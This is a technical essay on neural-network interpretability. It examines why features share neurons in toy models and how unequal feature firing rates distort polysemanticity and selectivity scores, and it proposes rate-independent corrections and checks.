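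The main objection to the demonstration is that its training data lets features share a neuron without causing errors. If features fired independently and often enough, an antipodal pair would cause errors, and one critic predicted that the number of shared neurons would then fall sharply, perhaps to zero after long training. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so they expected the competition among weights to dominate most of the time. They agreed that the effect of co-occurrence would be worth measuring.

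A small calculation suggests that the firing rate and the L1 penalty both affect which features share a neuron. Suppose feature A has a weight of +1 and feature B a weight of −1 on the same neuron, and another neuron is free. Both features fire independently at a rate p, with value 1. Turning B's direction towards the free neuron by an angle θ reduces the loss from collisions by 2p² sin²θ, which is roughly proportional to θ² when θ is small. But it also spreads B's activation over two neurons, which increases the L1 penalty roughly in proportion to θ. A small enough turn therefore always raises the total loss, so the pair is stable against small changes at any firing rate.

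B has to turn much farther before the total loss falls below its starting value when features fire rarely. With a penalty weight of 0.01, it must turn about 3 degrees if each feature fires 10% of the time, but about 23 degrees if each fires 1% of the time. Random variation between training batches could plausibly carry B past the smaller barrier. Chance sharing should therefore be harder to undo among rare features, which supports the reply, while the objection has more force for common ones.

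### Equally good solutions with different amounts of sharing

The incidental pairs show that features can share a neuron even when sharing isn't necessary. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes the same effect on a larger scale and a way to control it.

Jermyn and colleagues used inputs with 512 features, with an average of 8 active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the feature values into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover all 512. Unlike in the basic toy model, they could vary the number of neurons without changing the compression. To classify a neuron, they activated each feature alone at full strength and added up the neuron's activations. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of that total came from a single feature.

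Models with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, reached the same loss when trained at several different learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights), but they had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, 5 had two, and the other 4 had neurons that were mostly monosemantic. Models trained at low learning rates had many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to a large fraction of the features rather than just two.

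The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which plausibly remove interference, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, which kept every neuron inactive, and applied weight decay to the biases until neurons began to fire. They turned the weight decay off for the second half of training so it would not affect the final solution. Models trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was the same as before or slightly lower.

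Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these solutions are separate minima, with no path of equal loss connecting them. If there were such a path, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off, and they mostly did not see that.

The choice between equally good solutions depended on the task. When the network had to output the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic models had a lower loss, but starting with negative biases was no longer enough to reach them. Training also needed a high learning rate or weak weight decay.

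Even the most monosemantic models kept a group of about 64 neurons that responded to many features. Together, these neurons computed an approximately linear map that adjusted the model's confidence in its outputs. Their number matched the number of inputs, so some of the sharing in these models came from the 64-number bottleneck in front of the neurons, and adding neurons did not remove that sharing.

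### Telling the causes apart

A shared neuron looks the same whatever caused the sharing, but an experimenter who controls the data and training can change one condition at a time.

Adding neurons can show whether features share them because there are too few. In a model with 256 features and 512 neurons, a shortage can't explain any sharing, but the formula for chance collisions still predicts about 32 shared neurons. If the number of shared neurons falls in proportion to 1/m as the layer gets wider, chance is the likely cause. A larger layer needs new starting weights, so one should compare averages over many runs. Jermyn and colleagues found that more neurons made their models more monosemantic, and that having modestly more neurons than features was enough to give every feature at least one neuron of its own.

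Training with different seeds shows whether the same features share a neuron each time. In the four-feature example, the two common features would share a neuron in about a third of the runs if the pairing were random, but almost never if it depended on the loss. Telling the best pairing from the second best would take many more runs, because their losses are so close.

The test has to record which features share a neuron, not just how many. Across ten seeds, Guo and colleagues found almost no variation in the loss or in the fraction of features that a model represented. But the partners of independent features can differ from seed to seed. Such differences do not show that the sharing was avoidable, since a shortage of neurons can force features to share even when which ones share is random.

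Besides changing the seed, it is useful to change the learning rate or the starting biases. If features then share fewer neurons at the same loss, as in the experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, the original sharing was unnecessary.

One can test the effect of firing rates by swapping the rates of two features and retraining from the same starting weights. Suppose features A, B, C and D fire at rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01, and a trained model pairs A with D and B with C. In the second run, B fires at 0.01 and D at 0.3. If the rates determine the pairs, A should now share a neuron with B. If A still shares with D, although they are now the two common features, the starting weights probably determined the pair.

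This comparison requires long training, because rare features take longer to settle. Jermyn and colleagues also trained models with power-law firing rates, and the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off, because the models were still learning features too rare to affect the loss much. So a flat loss curve is not enough evidence that the pairs are final.

Co-occurrence can be changed without changing any firing rate. For example, one random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each input, can determine when A and B fire while keeping their original rates of 0.4 and 0.3. A fires when the number is below 0.4. If B fires when the number is between 0.4 and 0.7, the two never fire together. If B fires when it is below 0.3, B never fires without A. With independent firing, the model should put A and B on different neurons, since their collisions would dominate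 the loss. When they never fire together, they can share a neuron without colliding, and the sum of joint firing probabilities for the pairs A–B and C–D falls from 0.120 to 0.0002. This pairing goes from the worst of the three to by far the best, so a model that still keeps A and B apart is not responding to co-occurrence.

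## How uniformity scores work and how firing rates distort them

Comparing many neurons, or the same layer under different training conditions, requires a number for how polysemantic each neuron is. A uniformity score is any measure that rates a neuron as more polysemantic the more evenly its activation is spread over features. When features fire at unequal rates, the score depends heavily on whether it uses the strength of the neuron's response each time a feature fires or the total activation that feature produces over a dataset.

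Unless they name a source, the calculations below are worked examples, not published findings.

### From responses to a score

The conditional response aᵢ is the neuron's mean absolute activation when feature *i* is active alone. In a toy model, one can measure it by switching on the features one at a time. Dividing each response by the sum of all the responses gives shares s₁, s₂, … that add up to 1. There are several ways to summarise them:

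- **Largest share.** This is 1 for a monosemantic neuron and 1/k for a neuron that responds equally to *k* features. Its reciprocal, the sum of the responses divided by the largest one, is a count.
- **Entropy.** H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …) is 0 for a monosemantic neuron and ln k for *k* equal responses.
- **Exponential of the entropy.** This turns the entropy into a count, which is *k* for *k* equal responses.
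- **One over the sum of squared shares.** 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …) is also *k* for *k* equal responses.
- **Gini coefficient.** Economists use this to measure inequality of income. It is the average absolute difference between two shares, divided by twice the average share. With *n* features on the list and *k* equal responses, it is 1 − k/n, so a *lower* value means a more polysemantic neuron.

The exponential of the entropy and one over the sum of squares are both called an effective number of features. The table gives each score for a few neurons. The list has ten features, and the neurons do not respond to those not shown.

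| Responses | Largest share | Entropy | Exponential of entropy | One over sum of squares | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 |

The Gini coefficient depends on how many features are on the list, even if the neuron does not respond to most of them. With 100 features instead of ten, it is 0.99 for the monosemantic neuron and 0.98 for the one with two equal responses, so it barely distinguishes them.

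The counts belong to one family. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that ecologists know them as Hill numbers and use them to count the species in an ecosystem. The Hill number of order q is

(s₁^q + s₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

Order 0 counts every non-zero share, order 1 (taken as a limit) is the exponential of the entropy, and order 2 is one over the sum of squares. As q grows, the count approaches one over the largest share. Higher orders give less weight to small shares. Suppose one feature has half of a neuron's response and fifty others have 1% each. The count is 51 at order 0, 14.1 at order 1 and 3.9 at order 2, and it approaches 2 as q grows. So the choice of formula matters most for neurons with many weak responses, and much less for neurons that carry one or two features.

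Plettscher's bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, compares three ways to measure how many features a neuron carries. Counting the responses above a threshold requires choosing the threshold by hand, and it treats a response just above the threshold like a very large one. Entropy avoids this, but it is not a count, and it gives the same value to a neuron that carries one feature and a neuron that carries none. Plettscher therefore chose the sum of the responses divided by the largest. Taking the exponential of the entropy would have turned it into a count, but neurons with no response would still be a problem. Each response's share of their total is zero divided by zero, so any of these scores needs a separate rule for them.

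### Two ways to form the shares

A feature with firing rate pᵢ and conditional response aᵢ contributes pᵢaᵢ to the neuron's absolute activation on an average input, if we ignore any cancelling between features that fire together. Dividing each contribution by their sum gives *dataset shares*, as opposed to the *conditional shares* used so far. For two features, the ratio of the dataset shares is

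s₁/s₂ = (p₁/p₂) × (a₁/a₂)

The ratio of the conditional shares is just a₁/a₂. The two kinds of share are identical when all features fire equally often, so validating a score on a toy model with a single firing rate won't reveal the difference between them.

Some published scores use conditional responses, including the largest-share score that Jermyn and colleagues used to classify neurons. Using conditional responses mattered in their runs with power-law firing rates, where feature *i* fired at a rate proportional to i^(−1.1). The most common of the 512 features fired about 955 times as often as the rarest. With dataset shares, a neuron that responded equally to these two features would have had a largest share of 99.895%, just below the 99.9% cutoff for calling it monosemantic.

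Plettscher also gave features unequal firing rates, ranging from 0.2 to 0.4 in one experiment. Plettscher measured the neuron's response to each feature by raising that feature from 0 to 1, with all others at zero, and averaging the gradient of the neuron's activation along the way, so the rates did not enter the score either.

### Equal responses and unequal rates

Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to two features that fire at rates of 0.10 and 0.01. Its conditional shares are 0.5 and 0.5, which gives exactly 2 effective features. Its dataset shares are 0.10/0.11 and 0.01/0.11, or 0.909 and 0.091, which gives 1.36 effective features by entropy and 1.20 by squared shares. The table above has the same scores for responses of 1 and 0.1, so an effective number of 1.36 from dataset shares could result from a tenfold difference in firing rates alone or in responses alone.

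The distortion grows with the ratio of the two rates, whatever their absolute values.

| Ratio of firing rates | Larger dataset share | Exponential of entropy | One over sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

A ratio of 40 corresponds to firing rates of 0.4 and 0.01, as in the earlier example with four features. If a neuron needs at least 1.5 effective features to count as bisemantic, a neuron that responds equally to two features no longer qualifies once one feature fires about 6 times as often as the other. If the score uses squared shares, the neuron stops qualifying at a ratio of 3.7.

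In the four-feature example, with rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01, the arrangement with the lowest loss pairs common features with rare ones. The arrangement with the highest loss puts the two common features on one neuron and the two rare ones on the other. Even if every neuron responds equally to its two features, dataset shares give the neurons 1.12 and 1.26 effective features in the first arrangement and 1.98 and 1.89 in the second. Someone who trained models with increasingly unequal rates would see the number of effective features fall and might conclude that unequal rates make neurons more monosemantic, but it would fall even if the weights never changed.

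### Strong responses to rare features

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the neuron has a response of 1 to a feature that fires at a rate of 0.01 and a response of 0.1 to a feature that fires at a rate of 0.10. Both contributions are 0.01, so the dataset shares are equal and the neuron scores as perfectly bisemantic. The conditional shares are 0.909 and 0.091, so by that measure the neuron is nearly monosemantic.

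Weak responses to common features are likely in a crowded layer, because feature directions that are not quite orthogonal leave small weights on many neurons. If the neuron responded weakly to ten common features instead of one, dataset shares would give it 11 effective features. Conditional shares only partly solve this problem. They would give the main feature a share of 0.5 and the others 0.05 each, which makes 6.3 effective features by entropy, 3.6 by squared shares and 2 by the largest share. With many weak responses, the count depends on the order of the Hill number as well as on how the shares are formed.

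Polysemanticity scores can be too high for reasons that have little to do with firing rates. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied neurons that respond to both senses of a word such as "bank". They compared pairs of sentences in nine language models and found that the same word with two meanings produced more similar activations than two words with the same meaning. In their dataset of ambiguous words, about 57% of the activating input pairs for neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. A neuron that responds to such pairs may just be detecting the word. The effect of word form correlated only weakly with frequency (r = 0.15), so this appears to be largely a separate problem.

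### An entropy-based count for a whole layer

Bereska and colleagues use dataset shares to measure superposition in a layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations. Each autoencoder feature's share is its total absolute activation over all samples, divided by the total for all features. Their measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares and N is the number of neurons. They interpret a ψ above 1 as superposition.

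Firing rate affects the score from the first step, because a feature's total activation is the number of times it fires multiplied by its average strength when it does. Bereska and colleagues consider this an advantage over counting features above a threshold, since features that fire rarely or weakly then count for less. In the first MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 autoencoder features were active, but F was 5,600. The difference reflects both rare firing and weak activation, and it is impossible to tell from F alone how much each contributes.

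Unequal rates alone can produce a much larger gap. If 10,000 features all have the same strength when active, but feature *i* fires at a rate proportional to 1/i, their effective number is about 740 by entropy and 58 by squared shares.

In a small layer, unequal firing rates can push ψ below the threshold for superposition. Suppose two neurons store four features as two antipodal pairs, and an ideal autoencoder recovers all four with equal average strengths. With equal firing rates, F is 4 and ψ is 2. With rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01, F is 2.3 and ψ is 1.17. If one feature fires 40% of the time and the other three 1% of the time, F is 1.39 and ψ is 0.70, which would mean no superposition even though the layer still represents four features in two dimensions.

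This example also conflicts with Bereska and colleagues' description of F as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, for which they cite Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem concerns the average number of bits needed to record symbols drawn from a distribution, where common symbols can have shorter codes. But a linear readout needs four orthogonal directions to recover four independent features without interference, however rarely some of them fire. F is easier to defend as a measure of how diverse the layer's activity is. Bereska and colleagues come close to this view in their limitations section, where they call the measure a proxy for representational complexity and recommend using it for comparisons, not as a literal count.

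The main validation by Bereska and colleagues does not test the effect of unequal rates. They trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, and the measure computed from autoencoder activations correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the models' weights. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across models, but all features within a model shared the same sparsity. The features did differ in importance, so the high correlation shows that the measure tracks changes in how much a model stores when firing rates are equal.

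### Class imbalance in selectivity indices

Researchers face a similar problem when they measure whether a neuron in an image classifier is selective for one class of images. The classes correspond to features, and the number of images in each class corresponds to a feature's firing rate.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, compared several such measures on AlexNet, an image classifier. One of them was an index that Morcos and colleagues had used in 2018. It compares the mean activation for class A with the mean for all images outside class A:

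(mean for A − mean for the rest) / (mean for A + mean for the rest)

The second mean pools all the other images, so larger classes have more influence on it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images in ten classes, with 100 images in class A, and a neuron's activation is 1 for images in classes A and B and 0 for all others. With these activations fixed, the index for A is 0.80 if B has 100 images, 0.98 if B has 10, and 0.06 if B has 800.

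The selectivity formula in *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this by first averaging the activations within each class, then averaging the class means with equal weight. It compares the largest class mean with this overall average. In the example, the overall average is 0.2 however many images B has, so the selectivity is always (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or 0.67.

Even with equal weighting, the classes the neuron ignores dilute its response to B. With 1,000 classes of equal size, as in ImageNet, a neuron that responds equally to two classes and to nothing else has an index of 0.998 by the pooled formula and 0.996 by the equally weighted one, although its largest conditional share is only 0.5. This dilution may help explain why Gale and colleagues found that the pooled index gave misleadingly high estimates. The units it rated as most selective detected their class poorly because they missed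 many images of that class, responded to many images from other classes, or both.

A low value on such an index also doesn't show that a unit is uninformative. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which uses an index based on class means, notes that a unit with some information about many classes would get a low value.

### What top-activating examples leave out

In real networks, researchers often judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly. This method doesn't explicitly calculate each feature's share, but firing rates still affect the result, because a common feature has more chances to produce a very high activation.

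Suppose two features produce the same distribution of activations and never fire together. Each of the top examples then shows the rarer feature with a probability equal to its share of all firings. If the other feature fires ten times as often, this probability is 1/11, and the chance that the top 20 examples include none of the rarer feature is

(10/11)²⁰ ≈ 0.15

At a ratio of 40 to 1, the chance that 20 randomly drawn examples all show the more common feature is (40/41)²⁰, or about 0.61. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer feature at least once takes 32 examples at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 122 at 40 to 1. Even if the rarer feature does appear, a single odd example among 32 is easy to dismiss as noise.

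The top examples would be different if the features could fire together. In a toy model with independent features and two positive weights, the highest activations come from inputs where both features fire. With rates of 0.10 and 0.01 and values between 0 and 1, this happens on about 100 of 100,000 inputs. On about half of these, the activation is higher than either feature could produce alone, so all of the top 20 examples would contain both features. They would show that the neuron carries two features, although a researcher might mistake the pair for a single feature that requires both.

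Top examples also exaggerate small differences in strength. Suppose the two features fire equally often but never together. The first feature's activations are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.9. Their average responses are 0.5 and 0.45, which gives almost exactly 2 effective features. But if each fires 1,000 times, the first produces about 100 activations above 0.9 and the second produces none, so the top 20 examples all come from the first feature.

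Several published measures are based on a neuron's top-activating examples. The class selectivity index in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the class labels of these images and weights each label by how strongly its image activates the neuron. If a neuron responds equally to two classes and one class has ten times as many images as the other, the larger class will supply most of the labels.

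Gale and colleagues examined a similar measure called precision, which they computed as the highest proportion of a neuron's top 60 images that come from one class. Zhou and colleagues had earlier called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. By this rule, a neuron that responds equally to two classes would usually count as a detector for one of them if that class had well over three times as many images as the other. Gale and colleagues found that precision also gave misleadingly high estimates.

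The number of examples also affects the results. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes an index based on the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly. The ranking of neurons became more stable with more patches, but it still depended on how many were used.

Random sampling removes the preference for high activations but often misses rare features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles but fires on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have a 90% chance of containing neither. An explanation that mentioned only Socrates would then appear perfectly accurate, because it would correctly predict that the feature doesn't fire on any token in the sample.

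Their own test avoids this by asking a language model to rank three inputs, with low, medium and high activation, using only the explanation. This guarantees that the test includes the feature's stronger activations, but not that it includes both triggers. If Socrates and Los Angeles produce equal activations but Socrates appears ten times as often, most of the high-activation inputs will be about Socrates.

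### The hidden half of an antipodal pair

A score that uses only positive activations can miss the second feature of an antipodal pair even when the two features fire equally often. With weights of +1 and −1 in a layer that keeps both signs, absolute activations give each feature a share of 0.5. If we discard the negative activation, the first feature has a share of 1 and the neuron appears monosemantic. Top-activating examples can also miss the second feature, which appears only among the inputs with the most negative activations.

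Jermyn and colleagues leave negative values out of their largest-share score because activation functions such as GeLU produce them even when a neuron is inactive. That is reasonable for the layers they studied, but in the demonstration of chance sharing, where all the lasting pairs had opposite signs, the score would wrongly classify each of the roughly 64 shared neurons in the layer of 256 as monosemantic. For the absolute-value task, where a feature can be negative, Jermyn and colleagues changed the score to add a neuron's responses to the positive and negative versions of each feature.

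Taking absolute values doesn't help in a layer with a hidden ReLU, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Using gradients may not help either. Plettscher wanted to count every feature that significantly changes a neuron's activation in either direction, but measured the responses of ReLU neurons by switching on one feature from an input of all zeros. If the neuron is inactive at that input, a feature that can only suppress it has a measured response of zero. The suppression would show up only if another feature were already activating the neuron.

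### When rates belong in the score

Dataset shares are the right choice for describing what a neuron mostly responds to on real data. For the neuron that responds equally to features with firing rates of 0.10 and 0.01, the first feature is present on about 92% of the inputs that activate the neuron, if the two features fire independently. A label that names only that feature will usually be right, and 1.36 effective features describes the neuron's behavior on this data better than 2.

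Bereska and colleagues make a similar case for measuring activations instead of weights. A weight shows only that the network *could* use a feature, and an autoencoder can contain features that never become active. They also argue that because the L1 penalty limits total activation, training should allocate activation where it most improves the reconstruction. A feature's share of the total should then reflect its importance. They acknowledge that this link can fail, for example when a feature matters only in certain contexts.

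Zhang and Wang's reason is that some features account for much more of the activation than others. In the sparse autoencoders they examined, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, although each autoencoder had thousands of features. Misinterpreting one of these features distorts more of an analysis than misinterpreting a rarely active one. They also found that the quarter of features with the largest average share of the activation scored slightly worse on their monosemanticity test, at 61.8% compared with 64.1% for the rest.

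But Zhang and Wang use these weights differently from how a score based on dataset shares would. They test each feature separately, regardless of how much it contributes, and use the contributions only to choose which features to test and how to combine the results. A feature with two triggers therefore does not count as more monosemantic because one trigger is rare. Usage can affect how much a unit counts in a summary of the whole layer, but not how many meanings it has.

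Dataset shares are a poor choice for someone who plans to change the network. Removing the neuron to suppress the common feature would also damage the rare one, and on inputs where the rare feature fires, the damage would be as large as if that feature were common. Dataset shares are also a poor choice for finding rare but important features, because a score weighted by firing rate makes them easy to overlook.

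A rate-weighted score also depends on both the neuron and the dataset, so it can change when only the data changes. The example neuron's score would rise from 1.36 effective features to 2 on a dataset where its two features were equally common, although the neuron carries two features in both cases. Bereska and colleagues measured networks on ordinary images and on images altered to fool the networks. The difference between the two feature counts was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial, and the researchers could not explain why.

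## Correcting the score and checking it against other measures

Keeping firing rates out of a uniformity score requires measuring the neuron's response to each feature separately and weighting every feature equally. As before, calculations without a named source are worked examples.

### Giving every feature the same weight

In a toy model, the experimenter can switch on the features one at a time:

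1. Give the network an input of all zeros and record the neuron's value, which is its baseline.
2. Switch on one feature, record the neuron's value again and subtract the baseline.
3. Repeat this for every feature, keeping the sign of each response.
4. Divide the absolute responses by their sum and calculate the score from these shares.

This procedure doesn't use firing rates. Jermyn and colleagues used a similar one but didn't subtract a baseline, which matters for neurons with positive biases. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 0.2, a weight of 1 on feature A and no weight on 511 other features. Its value is 1.2 when A is active and 0.2 when any other feature is. Without subtracting the baseline, A's share is 1.2/103.4, or about 1%, even though the neuron carries only A. The polysemantic neurons in their models had positive biases, so the score may have exaggerated how evenly those neurons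 responded to different features.

If the neuron has a ReLU, it is best to record the value before the ReLU so that features with negative weights still count. If only the values after the ReLU are available, one can start from an input that already activates the neuron and see which features reduce its activation.

The values after the ReLU still help show what the next layer receives, but they depend on how strongly the features activate. With a bias of −0.5 and weights of 1 and 0.6, the neuron has 1.94 effective features by entropy before the ReLU. After the ReLU, it has 1.57 if the features are at full strength, and 1.26 if averaged over strengths between 0 and 1. A paper should therefore report the strength it used.

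In a network trained on real data, we can't switch on a single feature as cleanly. If the inputs are labeled, we can collect the same number of inputs for each feature and average the neuron's activation over each group. We can also keep the original dataset and divide the total activation during each feature's firings by the number of firings. Both methods estimate the average response per firing, but the second has fewer examples of rare features.

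Other active features can distort both estimates. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, which fires on 40% of inputs and has an average value of 0.5 when it fires. Feature B fires independently. The neuron's average activation is 0.5 when A is present and 0.2 when B is present, because A is also present on 40% of the inputs with B. These averages would give 1.8 effective features, although the neuron does not respond to B. Subtracting the average activation on inputs without each feature corrects this, leaving a response of 0.5 for A and zero for B.

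If B fires on 1% of inputs but never without A, the subtraction still leaves B with a false response of about 0.30. One then has to compare inputs that contain both features with inputs that contain only A. If the two features always fire together, no comparison within the dataset can separate them.

### The cost of rare features

Random sampling takes many inputs when features are rare. At a firing rate of 0.0001, getting 100 firings of a feature takes a million inputs on average, and about 1.17 million for a 95% chance of at least 100. An experimenter who can switch on features directly needs only 51,200 inputs to get 100 firings of each of 512 features.

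The number of firings needed depends on how much the activations vary. If a feature has a weight of 1 and its values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average response is 0.5. The standard error, or typical sampling error, of that average is 18% of the response after ten firings and about 6%, or 0.029, after 100.

Too few firings also bias the score, because taking absolute values turns random errors into positive responses. Suppose a neuron responds with strength 1 to one common feature and not at all to 1,000 rare ones. We estimate each rare response from ten firings, and other active features make the neuron's value vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average absolute error is about 0.025 per rare feature, which adds up to about 25 across all 1,000. The common feature's share of the total response is then about 4%, so the neuron looks extremely polysemantic.

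Dividing by the firing rate removes one error but can introduce another in the opposite direction. One solution is to count only responses that clearly exceed the noise. In this example, a cutoff of three standard errors would still let through about three false responses per neuron, which would reduce the common feature's share to 78%. With a cutoff of four, only about one neuron in 16 would have a false response. But a strict cutoff also discards weak but real responses, so papers should publish the number of firings behind each estimate along with the score.

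### Separating training from measurement

Unequal rates can also change what the network learns. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two dimensions, varying the firing rate of one feature while the others fired 5% of the time. With equal rates, the features formed a regular pentagon. The other features moved away from the varied feature as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. When it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs of the other features, and the model no longer represented the rare one.

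A fall in the number of effective features could therefore come from the neuron, the measurement or both. To separate these causes, one can train one network on equal rates and another on unequal rates, then measure each network both ways. Only two networks are needed because changing the measurement requires no retraining.

The average firing rate should be the same in both training sets, so that overall sparsity doesn't affect the comparison. For example, two features could each fire at a rate of 0.055 in one dataset, and at 0.10 and 0.01 in the other. The "equal" measurement uses conditional shares, and the "unequal" measurement uses dataset shares with rates of 0.10 and 0.01.

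This table gives the effective number of features, calculated from entropy, for one neuron in three imagined cases. The numbers are illustrative, not experimental.

| Training rates | Measurement rates | Responses don't change | Rare response weakens | Neuron gains a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal | Unequal | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Unequal | Equal | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
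| Unequal | Unequal | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

A researcher who measures each network on its own training data sees only the top and bottom rows. If the responses don't change, the score still falls from 2.00 to 1.36, entirely because of the measurement. In the next case, training on unequal rates reduces the response to the rare feature from 1 to 0.3. The researcher sees the score fall by 0.86, but it falls by only 0.28 when both networks are measured at equal rates. In the last case, the neuron goes from carrying one feature to carrying two, and the researcher sees the score rise by only 0.36.

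The effect of training is the difference between the two networks' scores under equal measurement, and the effect of measurement is the difference between the same network's scores under equal and unequal measurement. These effects are not additive, because the score is not linear in the responses. For example, in the case with the weaker response, switching to unequal measurement lowers the score by 0.64 in one network and 0.58 in the other.

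Jermyn and colleagues trained models on both equal and power-law firing rates and measured all of them with one feature active at a time. This covers the half of the check that shows whether the neurons differ. They didn't also compute a rate-weighted score, so their results can't show how much it would have distorted the comparison.

Neurons in separately trained networks do not correspond one to one, so a real version of the check should compare the distribution of scores across the layer and over many seeds. The networks also have to train long enough for their representations of the rare features to stabilize.

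### Measuring from the weights

Another way to keep firing rates out of the measurement is to use the weights instead of activations. For each feature in the basic toy model, Elhage and colleagues calculate its feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector for feature *i*, ‖wᵢ‖ is its length, and ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum in the denominator covers all features, including feature *i*. A feature with its own dimension has a dimensionality of 1. In an antipodal pair with weights of +1 and −1, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. When five features form a regular pentagon, each has a dimensionality of 2/5.

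The calculation doesn't need a dataset, and a tenfold difference in firing rates doesn't change the result if the weights stay the same. Squaring the overlaps makes negative weights count, so the calculation includes both features of an antipodal pair.

A feature's dimensionality is the same as the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues use to study how features divide a layer. They also show that it equals the squared correlation between a feature's value and its linear readout, but this holds only if all features are independent and have equal variance. With firing rates of 0.10 and 0.01 and uniform values, the squared correlations in an antipodal pair are about 0.90 for the common feature and 0.10 for the rare one, although both have a dimensionality of 1/2. Estimates of dimensionality based on correlations in a dataset would therefore depend on the firing rates again.

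A model can still represent a feature whose dimensionality is low. Bal trained models with 160 features and 20 dimensions. At a firing rate of 1%, the features had dimensionalities of about 0.08, below the study's threshold of 0.1 for features that might be missing. But their average squared length was about 1.40, so the models were representing them. With eight features per dimension, the average dimensionality cannot exceed 0.125, so a fixed threshold of 0.1 is too close to the value for a well-packed layer.

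Bal also describes a weakness in the score that depends on how the formula is written. The study's version, which uses wᵢ instead of ŵᵢ in the denominator, gives a value of 1 to a feature that has almost no weight and overlaps two strongly represented ones. The original formula gives about 0 in this example. However, it still gives a dimensionality of 1 to a very short direction orthogonal to all the others, so it helps to check ‖wᵢ‖² as well.

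Rotating the feature directions changes which neurons respond to a feature but not the feature's length or dimensionality, so neither number describes a neuron. A dimensionality of 1/2 also doesn't imply that the neurons are bisemantic. In the earlier four-neuron code, all six features have this dimensionality, but each neuron is active for three of them.

To describe a neuron, one has to read the weights to it from all the features. Elhage and colleagues plot these weights as a stack of bars for each neuron in their model with a hidden ReLU, so a polysemantic neuron has more than one bar in its stack. In this model, each weight is the same as the neuron's value before the ReLU when only that feature is switched on. In a deeper network, no single weight connects an input feature to a neuron, so one has to measure the responses instead.

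### Measures for networks with unknown features

Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index, from *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, doesn't require a list of features. For each channel (a set of image neurons that share weights) in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the method finds the 50 image patches with the highest activation. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, turns each patch into a vector. The method then groups the vectors into two to five clusters and calculates three numbers:

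- how well separated the clusters are
- how closely they match the class labels of the images
- how clearly each cluster matches one text description rather than another

The method compares each of the three measures with its values on randomised data, called a null distribution. It converts each difference to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiplies the three results. A neuron therefore scores highly only if all three measures are well above chance.

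The main result is that the index separates real neurons from randomised ones with an AUROC of 0.987 in a late layer and 0.940 in an earlier one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. This result doesn't show that the index can distinguish polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones, since both have more structure than random data.

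The calibration of the cluster separation also has a problem, because the method rotates all the patch vectors together to get the null distribution. A rotation doesn't change the distances between the vectors, so they should form the same clusters. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 1.000 that the paper reports for this component in the late layer.

Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters affect a neuron's activation by replacing the most activating patch in an image with other patches, for ten high-scoring neurons. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as causal evidence for the clusters, but if a neuron responded equally to both, a patch from either should have had about the same effect. The surrounding image may explain the difference, or the neuron may respond more strongly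 to one cluster.

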